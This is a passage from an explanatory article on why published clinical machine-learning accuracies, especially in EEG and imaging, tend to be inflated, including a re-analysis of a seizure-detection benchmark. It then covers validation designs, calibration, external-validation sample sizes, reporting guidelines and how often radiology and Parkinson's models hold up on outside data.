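Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used the competition's scans to imitate the smaller studies. A linear classifier trained and tested on 1,868 people was 61% accurate. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 people and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100.

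They also varied the training and test sets separately. One classifier, trained on 1,254 people, had accuracies from 35% to 95% on different test sets of 20 people, and scored 70% or more on 30% of those sets. Classifiers trained on only 20 people and tested on a set of 300 never scored above 69%. The high scores therefore came from small test sets. This linear classifier stopped improving after about 30 training participants, so the experiment can't show how training size affects a large network.

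Published scores from small samples tend to be too high because teams with disappointing results are less likely to publish. Without that selection, scores would be too low as often as too high. In reviews of brain-imaging studies, Varoquaux found that reported accuracy usually fell as sample size grew. His separate survey of sample sizes covered 642 studies, with a median of 89 samples. He estimated that cross-validation on 100 samples is typically off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Even with independent samples and a fixed model, the error would be about 7 points.

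Reported accuracy also falls as sample size grows in clinical speech research. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) started from 77 studies that distinguished healthy people from people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. Across the 59 classifiers with usable data, reported accuracy fell by 0.04 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If that is the natural logarithm, reported accuracy would be about nine percentage points lower in a study ten times as large.

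Berisha and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting and selective publication, but some of it may have other causes. Larger studies often recruit more varied patients, which makes the task harder. The analysis also kept only the best model from each paper, and picking the best of several scores inflates the results of small studies most.

In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, the same group (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) later tried to correct for the bias. They assumed that true accuracy rises towards a limit as sample size grows, that overfitting adds an error that shrinks with sample size, and that teams publish only scores above some threshold. They fitted this model to published brain-imaging accuracies and compared the estimated limits with accuracies from later, larger studies.

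| Patients compared with healthy people | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The results for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall inside their intervals. The autism result is well below its interval, so either that study's model was poor or the correction removed too little of the bias. The method also makes the strong assumption that one curve describes every model in a field.

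Small test sets also make it hard to tell which of two models is better. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated how often papers' claims to beat earlier models are probably false. It found that this was more common for classification than for outlining organs or tumours, although the classification studies had larger test sets, with a median of 500 images against 62. A likely reason is that each image gives only a right or wrong result in classification but a graded score in outlining. *The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, re-examined 25 studies that detect mental disorders from voice recordings and identified training with a single random seed, leakage and the lack of large, naturalistic datasets as three recurring faults.

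### A seizure benchmark with two test patients

A recent dispute over the CHB-MIT seizure dataset involves a code error, an unfair comparison and a very small test set. *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets* (Dani and Liebe, 2026) proposed a way to adapt an EEG model to a new hospital without labels and with little compute. Dani and Liebe continued the model's pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the new dataset, updating only the last layer of the encoder. They then trained a linear probe to detect seizures and compared it with a probe on the unadapted model. Adapted BIOT scored 36.2 AUROC points higher and adapted CBraMod 29.5 points higher, where a point is 0.01.

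For *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) re-ran the released code and wrote their own version. The table gives AUROC in points, where 50 is chance. Each re-run's score is averaged over five seeds on the original two test patients.

| | BIOT, frozen | BIOT, adapted | Gain | CBraMod, frozen | CBraMod, adapted | Gain |
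|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 46.9 | 83.1 | +36.2 | 54.1 | 83.7 | +29.5 |
| Re-run, adaptation starts from random weights | 52.1 | 90.2 | +38.1 | 65.4 | 86.8 | +21.5 |
| Re-run, adaptation starts from pretrained weights | 52.1 | 52.6 | +0.5 | 65.4 | 74.0 | +8.7 |
| Pretrained weights and corrected probe | 55.0 | 54.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 | +0.01 |

The released code has an error. It loads the pretrained weights for the adaptation step only if the user fills in a particular setting, and none of the released files fill it in. By default, it compares a network adapted from random weights with a frozen network that has the pretrained weights. For BIOT, loading the pretrained weights was enough to remove the gain.

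Johny and Sankoorikal could not confirm that the published scores came from these default settings, and none of their configurations reproduced all the published CHB-MIT scores. But when they used the released classifier, the adapted random network and the frozen pretrained one differed by 36.0 points, almost exactly the published gain for BIOT.

The comparison between the frozen and adapted CBraMod models was unfair to the frozen one. CBraMod's last layer turns its features back into an EEG signal for the fill-in task in pretraining, and the released probe read this layer's output instead of the encoder's features. The probe also left dropout on, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and adds noise to its output. Adaptation retrains the last layer, so it could partly compensate for these problems, while the frozen model could not. After the researchers corrected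 both settings, the frozen model scored 92.0, higher than the adapted model's published score.

Training the probe too little can disadvantage one side in the same way. On the Siena seizure dataset, adaptation raised BIOT's score by 9.2 points when every probe trained for ten passes through the data with fixed settings. Johny and Sankoorikal then tried 30 combinations of settings for each version of the model, with up to 500 passes. The frozen model's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from adaptation fell to 1.7 points. Adapting BIOT on random noise instead of EEG had also produced 7.6 of the original 9.2 points, so most of that gain did not depend on learning about brain signals.

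The small test set comes from a preprocessing script that BIOT's developers released. The script puts case folders chb23 and chb24 in the test set and chb21 and chb22 in the validation set, so one child, who has two folders, is in both the training and the validation data. Johny and Sankoorikal confirmed that 14 papers use this protocol, including those on BIOT, CBraMod and CSBrain. They found evidence in the code for eight papers and in the text for six, and list five more as probable. They make no claim about the other papers' results.

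Scores differed widely between the two test patients. Frozen BIOT scored 41.2 on one and 64.0 on the other, while the same network with random weights scored 97.0 and 86.1. On this split, adapting from random weights beat adapting from pretrained weights by 35.8 points, with an interval of 33.0 to 38.5 across five seeds. When the researchers tested on five groups of children in turn, the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval of −16.8 to 17.1. The narrow interval reflects only the variation between training runs, because the patients stayed the same.

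The test set contains two patients, but it looks much larger because it has 16,964 ten-second windows, 252 of them labelled as seizures. However, 206 of the 252 are extra windows that the script cuts from the same seizures every five seconds, so neighbouring ones share half their signal. The script also labels an ordinary window as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it, so windows from the middle of a seizure count as normal. This mislabelled 70 of the 114 ordinary test windows that contained seizure activity. Neither problem explains why random weights did so well on this split.

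Johny and Sankoorikal corrected the labels, removed the extra windows from the test data and repeated the comparison over five groups of patients in each dataset. CBraMod gained between 0.0 and 0.3 points on CHB-MIT and two versions of the Siena data. With the fixed probe settings, BIOT gained 1.9 points on CHB-MIT and 9.2 and 4.1 points on the two Siena versions. Ordinary intervals for BIOT's two Siena gains excluded zero, but all three of its intervals included zero after the Nadeau–Bengio correction.

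Dani and Liebe had also concluded that the number of patients doesn't matter if the total number of windows stays the same, which would let a hospital adapt a model using long recordings from a few people. On the original CHB-MIT split, the re-analysis found no gain from adaptation at any number of patients, so the data can't test this claim. On Siena, the score varied just as little with the number of patients when the researchers adapted the model on noise.

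In their re-analysis, Johny and Sankoorikal decided to use the corrected probe after seeing earlier results, although its design matches the linear probe that Dani and Liebe describe. They also added the wider search for probe settings and several other checks later, but wrote down the rules for each before running it. After tuning, they made 18 related comparisons between adapted and frozen models. In 12, the gain was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and the other six were inconclusive. They chose that margin themselves, and only two of the 18 would qualify with a margin of 1 point. The results rule out gains as large as the published ones in these tests, but a small benefit is still possible.

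They also did not have the Temple University recordings that Dani and Liebe used for their other two tasks, so they could not run the same check on the reported gains in detecting abnormal recordings, 3.3 points for BIOT and 14.7 for CBraMod. The released code has the same default setting for those tasks.

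## Which validation design answers which clinical question?

The patients held out of training determine what a test score can show. A hospital may want to know whether a model will work on its own next patient, at another hospital, or on next year's patients, and each question needs a different test.

| Design | What researchers hold out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-wise k-fold | A group of people at a time | Would this training procedure work on new people from the same source? |
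| Leave-one-subject-out | One person at a time | The same question |
| Nested cross-validation | A group at a time, with a second split inside the training data | The same question, when the researchers also have to choose settings |
| Leave-one-site-out | One hospital at a time | Would the procedure work at another hospital of this kind? |
| Later period | Everyone recorded after a certain date | Does the model keep working at this hospital as time passes? |
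| External validation | People from a source that played no part in development | Does this finished model work there? |
| Prospective silent trial | People who arrive after the hospital installs the model | Does the finished model work on live data? |

### Testing within one dataset

Small studies usually use **subject-wise k-fold cross-validation** instead of a single split into training and test data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against single random splits, partly because a team that dislikes its result can draw another split. After cross-validating on, say, 65 people, the researchers train the final model on all 65 and use the cross-validated score to estimate how well it will perform.

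Scoring a model on its own training patients does not reliably show how well it will predict outcomes in new patients. Collins and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a model to predict death within 28 days, using 14 inputs, ten of which were noise. In the smallest samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, compared with 0.815 for a model fitted to the whole trial.

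A k-fold score estimates performance only on new people from the same source, and a model can still score well by detecting differences in how the clinic recorded patients and controls.

**Leave-one-subject-out** supports the same claim and trains on slightly more people in each round (64 instead of 52). It works well when each person supplies examples of every class, as in sleep staging. When each person has one diagnosis, it can produce a misleading AUROC. For example, a model that has learned nothing might always output the share of Alzheimer's patients in its training data. If the held-out person is one of the 36 patients, 35 of the other 64 people are patients, and the output is 54.7%. If the held-out person is a control, 36 of the other 64 are patients, and the output is 56.3%. Every control therefore gets a higher score than every patient, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Five folds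 with a similar mix of diagnoses in each largely avoid this.

**Nested cross-validation** is for teams that also have to choose settings, such as the learning rate or whether to use LoRA. With 65 people and eight candidate set-ups it works like this:

1. Divide the people into five outer groups of 13, with a similar share of patients in each.
2. Set the first outer group aside.
3. Divide the other 52 people into four inner groups of 13.
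4. Train each of the eight set-ups on three inner groups and score it on the fourth. Rotate until each inner group has been the test group once. This takes 32 training runs.
5. Pick the set-up with the best average inner score, and use the same inner predictions to pick the cutoff.
6. Train that set-up on all 52 people and predict the 13 from step 2, once.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer groups, and calculate the score from all 65 predictions.
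8. To build the model for use, run the search again on all 65 people and train the winner on all of them.

The whole process takes 206 runs if step 8 uses five groups. The score from step 7 describes the whole search, so different rounds can pick different set-ups. In nested selection, Alve settled ties by the set-up's name so that nobody had to make a judgement.

Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside it. If a team has already tried three versions of the analysis outside it and kept the best one, the score is still too high. Alve points out that only a plan registered in advance or a new cohort can solve this problem.

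### Another hospital, a later period and live data

**Leave-one-site-out** validation trains a model on all hospitals but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this until every hospital has been the test set. Collins and colleagues call it internal-external cross-validation. During model development, they prefer it to reserving one hospital as a test set, because the final model can then learn from every hospital. They accept reserving one hospital as a compromise when the dataset is very large and training is slow.

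Like other forms of cross-validation, this design doesn't test the final model. With three hospitals, it also measures the variation between them from only three scores.

**Testing on a later period** shows whether a model still works after patients and practice change at one hospital. The staff, equipment and local referral pattern may be much the same, so the test is usually easier than one at another hospital. Collins and colleagues advise against holding back later patients during development, again because it wastes data, though they see value in checking whether performance declined over the study period.

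Papers often call a test on data newer than the training data "prospective", but the word has two meanings. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) recommends that researchers specify whether the test patients' data were collected after the study began or came from existing records that postdate the training data. In the second case, the researchers could have looked at the results before they chose a model.

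In a **prospective silent trial**, the hospital runs the finished model on every new patient, but nobody who treats the patient sees the output. Months later, researchers compare the outputs with the final diagnoses. This reveals problems that don't show up in a tidy research dataset, such as recordings with missing electrodes or patients whom the original study would have excluded.

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the model's predictions, so the predictions can't change the outcomes used to judge them. If doctors acted on a predicted risk and prevented the outcome, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm. But a silent trial can't show whether the model helps patients, which requires a trial in which doctors use it. A silent trial can also be slow. If 5% of patients have the disease, collecting 100 cases takes about 2,000 patients.

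### Why one external validation does not cover the others

An external validation can test a model on data from a different period, place, type of equipment or kind of patient. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that success in one setting shows only how the model performed there at that time, and they give examples of each kind of difference.

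Testing a model on later patients shows whether its predictions stay accurate over time. Researchers used 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals to build models that predict acute kidney injury, then tested them on records through 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the patient population got older.

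**Place.** One model for predicting death from COVID-19 was tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. A team testing it in only one hospital might have seen a score near either end of that range and misjudged how well it would work in other hospitals.

A network trained to find hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out patients. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight and pain, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. Such a model could perform well at a second hospital that also sends urgent cases to a particular scanner, but poorly at a third that doesn't.

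**Population.** In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the others. All the models ranked patients better at the cancer centres. A model's AUROC can also fall in a more uniform group, even if its predictions are just as good, because similar people are harder to rank.

Outcome labels can vary too. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. A model that learned one hospital's labels will look worse at a hospital that labels differently, even if it reads the images equally well.

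Moving a model to another hospital usually changes several of these things at once, so the cause of a poor result is unclear, and a good result may come from easier patients. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that even good results at dozens of sites can't guarantee good results at the next, and they recommend a local test before each hospital uses a model. This is sound advice, but it is difficult for a small hospital to follow because a precise test needs hundreds of patients.

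### What "unchanged" requires

An external validation tests a finished model, so the researchers have to fix three things before they see the new data.

The first is the weights, including those of the final classifier. If researchers train a new classifier on the outside patients, as Zare did with the Korean dementia recordings, the test is not an external validation.

The preprocessing also has to stay the same. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the many small decisions that EEG preprocessing involves. Researchers commonly remove slow drifts below a cutoff between 0.1 and 1 Hz, for instance, and moving that cutoff can shift the timing of slow brain responses. One published pipeline treats an electrode as faulty if its signal is flat for more than five seconds or correlates too weakly with the others, then estimates the missing signal from the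 remaining electrodes. If a team relaxes this rule because the new hospital's recordings are noisy, it is no longer validating the same model.

Some rules must allow for local conditions from the start. Mains electricity contaminates EEG at 50 Hz in some countries and 60 Hz in others, so the frozen rule should be to remove the local mains frequency. Razmara and colleagues also recommend that a person check the electrodes that the software marks as faulty. That person becomes part of the model and should not know the diagnoses.

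Finally, the researchers keep the decision threshold fixed. If development produced a cutoff of 0.37, they use 0.37 at the new hospital. Picking the cutoff that works best on the new patients would mean choosing the model by its test score.

The unchanged model may rank patients well but give the wrong risks, in which case researchers can recalibrate it. Suppose a model was trained on the 36 Alzheimer's patients and 29 controls, so 55% of its training group had the disease, and a clinic wants to use it on patients of whom 5% have the disease. The odds of disease are 36/29 = 1.24 in the study and 1/19 = 0.053 in the clinic, so the simplest correction multiplies every predicted odds by 0.053/1.24 = 0.042. A predicted risk of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 14.5%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC.

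Recalibration is legitimate, but it produces a new model. Researchers should report the unchanged model's results first and the recalibrated model's separately, ideally from patients whose data were not used for recalibration.

### Measures beyond AUROC

**Calibration** often fails first in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a series of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no systematic decline.

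Two numbers summarise calibration. The observed/expected ratio divides the number of actual cases by the number the model predicted, and was 2.8/7.6 = 0.37 for EuroSCORE at the end. The calibration slope measures whether the risks are too spread out. It comes from fitting

log odds of the outcome = a + b × (log odds predicted by the model)

where b is the slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Overfitting typically gives a slope below 1, which means that the high risks are too high and the low ones too low. The COVID-19 model had an average slope of 0.5. With a = 0, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% would then have a true risk of 75%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of 25%.

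**Sensitivity at a fixed threshold** is closer than AUROC to how clinics use a model. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) reports that the first autonomous tools cleared to screen for diabetic eye disease output only "refer" or "don't refer" at a fixed cutoff. Much of the research reports accuracy over several grades of severity and sets no cutoff. An AUROC alone can hide a useless decision rule. At its chosen cutoff, Alve's phone-data model found only one of the seven students with depression.

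**Predictive value** is the chance that the model's answer is right for a particular patient, and it depends on how common the disease is. In the opening section's invented example, the model labelled 40 people as Alzheimer's patients and was right about 30 of them, a positive predictive value of 75%. Now suppose a clinic uses it, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 older people, 50 of whom have the disease:

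| | Model output: Alzheimer's | Model output: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Alzheimer's disease | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Without | 328 | 622 | 950 |

Only 42 of the 370 people the model flags are ill, so the positive predictive value falls to 11%. A negative result is right 98.7% of the time, but 95% of the people tested were healthy. The real figures would probably be worse, because early cases are harder to detect than the established ones that studies usually recruit.

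**Net benefit** puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. It is

(true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / number of people

where p is the risk at which doctors think further testing becomes worthwhile. At p = 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. The model's net benefit per 1,000 people is then 42 − 328/9 = 5.6, as if it had found 5.6 patients with no false alarms. Testing nobody gives 0, and testing everybody gives 50 − 950/9 = −55.6, so the model is slightly better than either. If the follow-up test is unpleasant enough that doctors set p at 20%, the model's net benefit is 42 − 328/4 = −40, and the clinic would do better without it.

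### How many outside patients?

Many external validations are too small. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) supported this rule in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by resampling a large dataset. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predicted risks vary. For yes-or-no outcomes, they propose calculating the sample size needed to estimate the observed/expected ratio, calibration slope, AUROC and net benefit, each with a confidence interval of a chosen width, and using the largest of the four sample sizes.

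Their example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that the model was well calibrated, that its AUROC was 0.77, and that 43% of patients would deteriorate.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Standardised net benefit, p = 10% | 0.2 | 38 |
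| Standardised net benefit, p = 30% | 0.2 | 407 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. Narrowing the interval for the slope from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients, which Riley and colleagues find hard to justify for a small gain in precision.

The first row comes from a short formula,

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, here 0.056. If only 5% of patients had the outcome, the same relative precision would take about 6,000 patients.

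With only 100 patients, calibration is almost impossible to judge. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of this size, using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

A brain-imaging model predicted the intensity of back pain. In 53 test patients, it explained 40% of the variation in pain, with an interval of 20% to 60%. A precise estimate would take 886 patients.

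Few teams can recruit on this scale for EEG. Those with an existing dataset can use its sample size to calculate how wide the intervals will be, then decide whether the test is worth doing. They can also combine data from several hospitals.

### A plan for 120 patients at three hospitals

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an EEG foundation model to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from other causes of memory complaints. Each of three hospitals has recorded 40 people, half of whom have Alzheimer's disease. The proportion must be the same at each hospital, because otherwise a model could succeed by identifying which hospital made the recording.

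1. **Write the plan down first.** The team registers the question, the main measure (AUROC, with one averaged score per person) and every step below.
2. **Choose the encoder.** It picks one whose published pretraining list includes none of the three hospitals, and fixes the filters, electrode rules and window length.
3. **Limit the candidates to three.** These are a penalised logistic regression on the power in each frequency band, a linear probe, and LoRA with one fixed learning rate and number of passes through the data. A longer list would mostly give the team more chances to pick a lucky winner.
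4. **Hold out one hospital at a time.** Within the other 80 people, the team uses five inner groups of 16, balanced by hospital and diagnosis, to pick the best candidate and a cutoff that detects 90% of the Alzheimer's patients. It trains the winner on all 80 and tests it once on the third hospital, at that cutoff.
5. **Report each hospital separately, then the average.** If the AUROC at one hospital is 0.75, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.90. For the average of three such hospitals it is about 0.66 to 0.84, or somewhat wider in practice because this treats the trained models as fixed.
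6. **Run the controls.** The team shuffles the diagnoses within each hospital and repeats steps 4 and 5 at least 19 times, the fewest that can give p = 0.05. It also checks how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis.
7. **Build the final model.** The team repeats the inner selection on all 120 people, trains the winner on everyone, and freezes the weights, preprocessing and cutoff.
8. **Find a fourth hospital.** An interval 0.1 wide around an AUROC of 0.75 takes about 364 people if half of them have Alzheimer's disease. Calibration will probably take more. A silent trial comes after that.

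LoRA needs at most 24 runs for steps 4 and 7, which take up to two days on one graphics card at two hours per run. Nineteen shuffles add about four weeks, which is the main reason to keep the search small.

Some reviewers would prefer the team to hold out one hospital as an external test set. This would give one clean test of a finished model, but the model would train on 80 people instead of 120, and the interval of 0.60 to 0.90 would be too wide to support a conclusion. Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require external validation in every development paper, because teams may then report whichever external result looks favourable.

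After step 7, the team can claim how accurately its procedure ranked patients at one of these hospitals when trained on the other two. It can't yet claim anything about how the final model would perform at a fourth. It should also be careful about interpreting differences between the three, because AUROCs of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 could arise by chance even if the model worked equally well at all of them.

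The plan for an MRI model is nearly the same. The frozen preprocessing would include steps such as aligning and rescaling the images, and the team would record each scanner's model and settings to check whether scores depend on them.

### Reporting guidelines and compliance

Recent guidelines cover this kind of study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging how well researchers built a model and whether its reported performance is likely to be biased.

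| Topic | What researchers report under TRIPOD+AI | What a reader checks with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | How they used and divided the data, and how many participants and cases were in each part | Is there evidence that the split avoided leakage? |
| Choosing settings | All the steps in building the model, including tuning, and the method of internal validation | Did cross-validation repeat every one of those steps? |
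| Sample size | Why the study was large enough, separately for development and testing | Was the test sample a reasonable size? |
| Outside data | How the setting, eligibility rules, inputs and outcomes differ from the development data | Are the participants representative? |
| Performance | Estimates with confidence intervals, and any variation between hospitals | Did the researchers assess calibration, discrimination and net benefit appropriately? |
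| Changes to the model | Any recalibration, and the performance afterwards | |

Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI requires external validation. TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers report, not how they should test a model, so a paper with only internal validation can comply fully. Under PROBAST+AI, a model without external validation can be rated at high risk of bias, but readers may still rate the risk as low if the dataset was large and the internal validation sound.

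The third guideline, STARD-AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It would suit a team that tests a finished model's diagnoses against those of specialists.

Compliance with reporting checklists is generally poor. Among the 53 studies reviewed in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026), those that used machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, while those that used conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD checklist. The two checklists differ, and many of the machine-learning studies probably came out before TRIPOD+AI existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found higher average compliance with TRIPOD+AI,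 60%, in 28 studies of AI for sexual health in cancer patients. But only four of the 28 reported on model updating, and only five on variation in performance.

Researchers often leave out the details readers need to detect leakage. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Experts in Temporomandibular Joint MRI Interpretation* (2026) covers five studies of jaw-joint scans. All five reported splitting their data into training and test sets, but they generally didn't make clear whether they had kept all of each patient's scans in the same set.

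Studies also tend to report AUROC more than calibration or clinical usefulness. Of 75 studies on sepsis in intensive care, 64 gave an AUROC, 38 reported calibration, 37 assessed clinical usefulness and three tested the model prospectively, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026). Abstracts often omit confidence intervals. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) describes a survey of abstracts on joint replacement in which fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval for performance, and the share did not rise over time.

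In the imaging reviews, only a minority of studies tested their models on outside data. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found external validation in 11 of 34 imaging studies, and *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer's disease* (2026) found an independent test set in two of nine. These counts depend on how external validation is defined. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) reviewed seven models for an infection that affects dialysis patients and found external validation in 14% under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. None of the seven had been tested prospectively.

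## How often do published clinical AI results hold up on outside data?

Researchers test only a minority of published clinical AI models on patients from another source. When they do, the score falls in about four cases out of five. The typical loss is a few hundredths of AUROC, but in the largest review of radiology models about one in four models lost 0.10 or more.

Few reviews can show both how often researchers test models on outside data and how much the scores change. A review limited to models tested on outside data can measure the change but can't count the models that had no such test. A review of a whole field can count the tests, but it usually finds few papers that report internal and outside scores for the same model.

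### How many models face an outside test

The share of studies that test a model on outside data varies widely by field. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) found such a test in two of 61 studies. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) found external validation in 20 of 264 studies (7.6%). *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* reports that 13.7% of 153 machine learning applications in mental health attempted it. The share was 18.8% in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) and 11 of 47 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026), a review of type 2 diabetes. The highest shares were 27 of 75 studies on sepsis in intensive care, in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*,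 and 14 of 30 on ulcerative colitis, in *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*.

The broadest count comes from the RAISE review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, which covers 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 169 (31%) used external validation, 60 with public data and 109 at another institution. Most of the 109 came from 2018 and 2019, as did 76% of all the studies in the review, so the share tested at another institution hardly changed.

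These percentages are only roughly comparable. Pinto Neto and Pinho read the most-cited papers for each kind of data, not a random sample, and counted only tests on a different cohort, site or dataset. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found outside tests in nine of 29 studies, but they also counted tests on patients from a later period. Several of the sepsis studies built a model on one public database and tested it on another, most often using MIMIC and eICU. Those are real outside tests, but when many teams use the same pair, their results all come from the same hospitals.

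### Radiology: many small losses and some large ones

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected every paper they could find in the PubMed database, from January 2015 to April 2021, that tested a deep-learning diagnosis from images on both internal and outside data. They found 83 studies with 86 algorithms, about half of them for the chest. Of the 86, 70 scored lower on outside data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review, has the full distribution:

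| Change on outside data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1.1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 | 46.5% |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24.4% |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24.4% |

The outside datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets, so some of these changes are noise. But noise raises scores as often as it lowers them. Scores fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and rose by that much for only four, so something systematic also lowered the scores.

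Yu and colleagues found that none of the study characteristics they examined was associated with the size of the change in performance. These included the size of the development dataset and the number of institutions that supplied it, although earlier research had suggested that larger datasets help. The 86 algorithms covered many diseases and types of scan, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

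Kelly and colleagues could compare internal and outside scores in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on outside data on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. This average combines different measures, since many studies outlined organs or tumours and scored the overlap with a human outline, while others reported AUROC or accuracy. Performance fell by more than 10% in 17 studies (22%), close to the 24% of algorithms with a large fall in the review by Yu and colleagues. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some papers, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation.

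A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller. It includes only six studies of CT and MRI, from a search covering January 2022 to June 2025. Four of them reported AUROC on both internal and external data, and it was 0.01 to 0.04 lower on the external data. These figures deserve caution because the review has some errors. For example, its table describes a model for scans of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat, as a detector of prostate cancer.

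One of the six models, which detects neck fractures on CT scans, had a much larger drop in performance. In an older group of trauma patients, its sensitivity held at 86%, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it would wrongly flag 30 of every 100 people without a fracture instead of 6. The outside test had only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 95% interval for specificity is about 56% to 81%, which is still far below 94%.

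Some failures are much worse than the averages. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* tested three published models, with reported AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.95, and three trained for the study, which scored 0.71 to 0.79 on the same validation data. On three outside datasets, all six scored between 0.44 and 0.65. None was useful on those datasets, so the published models' higher original scores made no practical difference.

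The gap between internal and outside performance doesn't seem to have narrowed over time. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) reviewed models that predict whether treatment before surgery will eliminate an oesophageal tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, AUROCs rose slightly on internal data and drifted down on outside data. Later studies may have chosen harder outside tests, which would also produce this pattern.

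### Parkinson's disease, study by study

The Parkinson's review is the most detailed recent source, because Pinto Neto and Pinho list the outcome of every outside test. Across 252 studies that reported accuracy, the median was 95.3%. Only ten of the 20 externally tested models had an outside score comparable with an internal one:

| Data | Measure | Internal | Outside |
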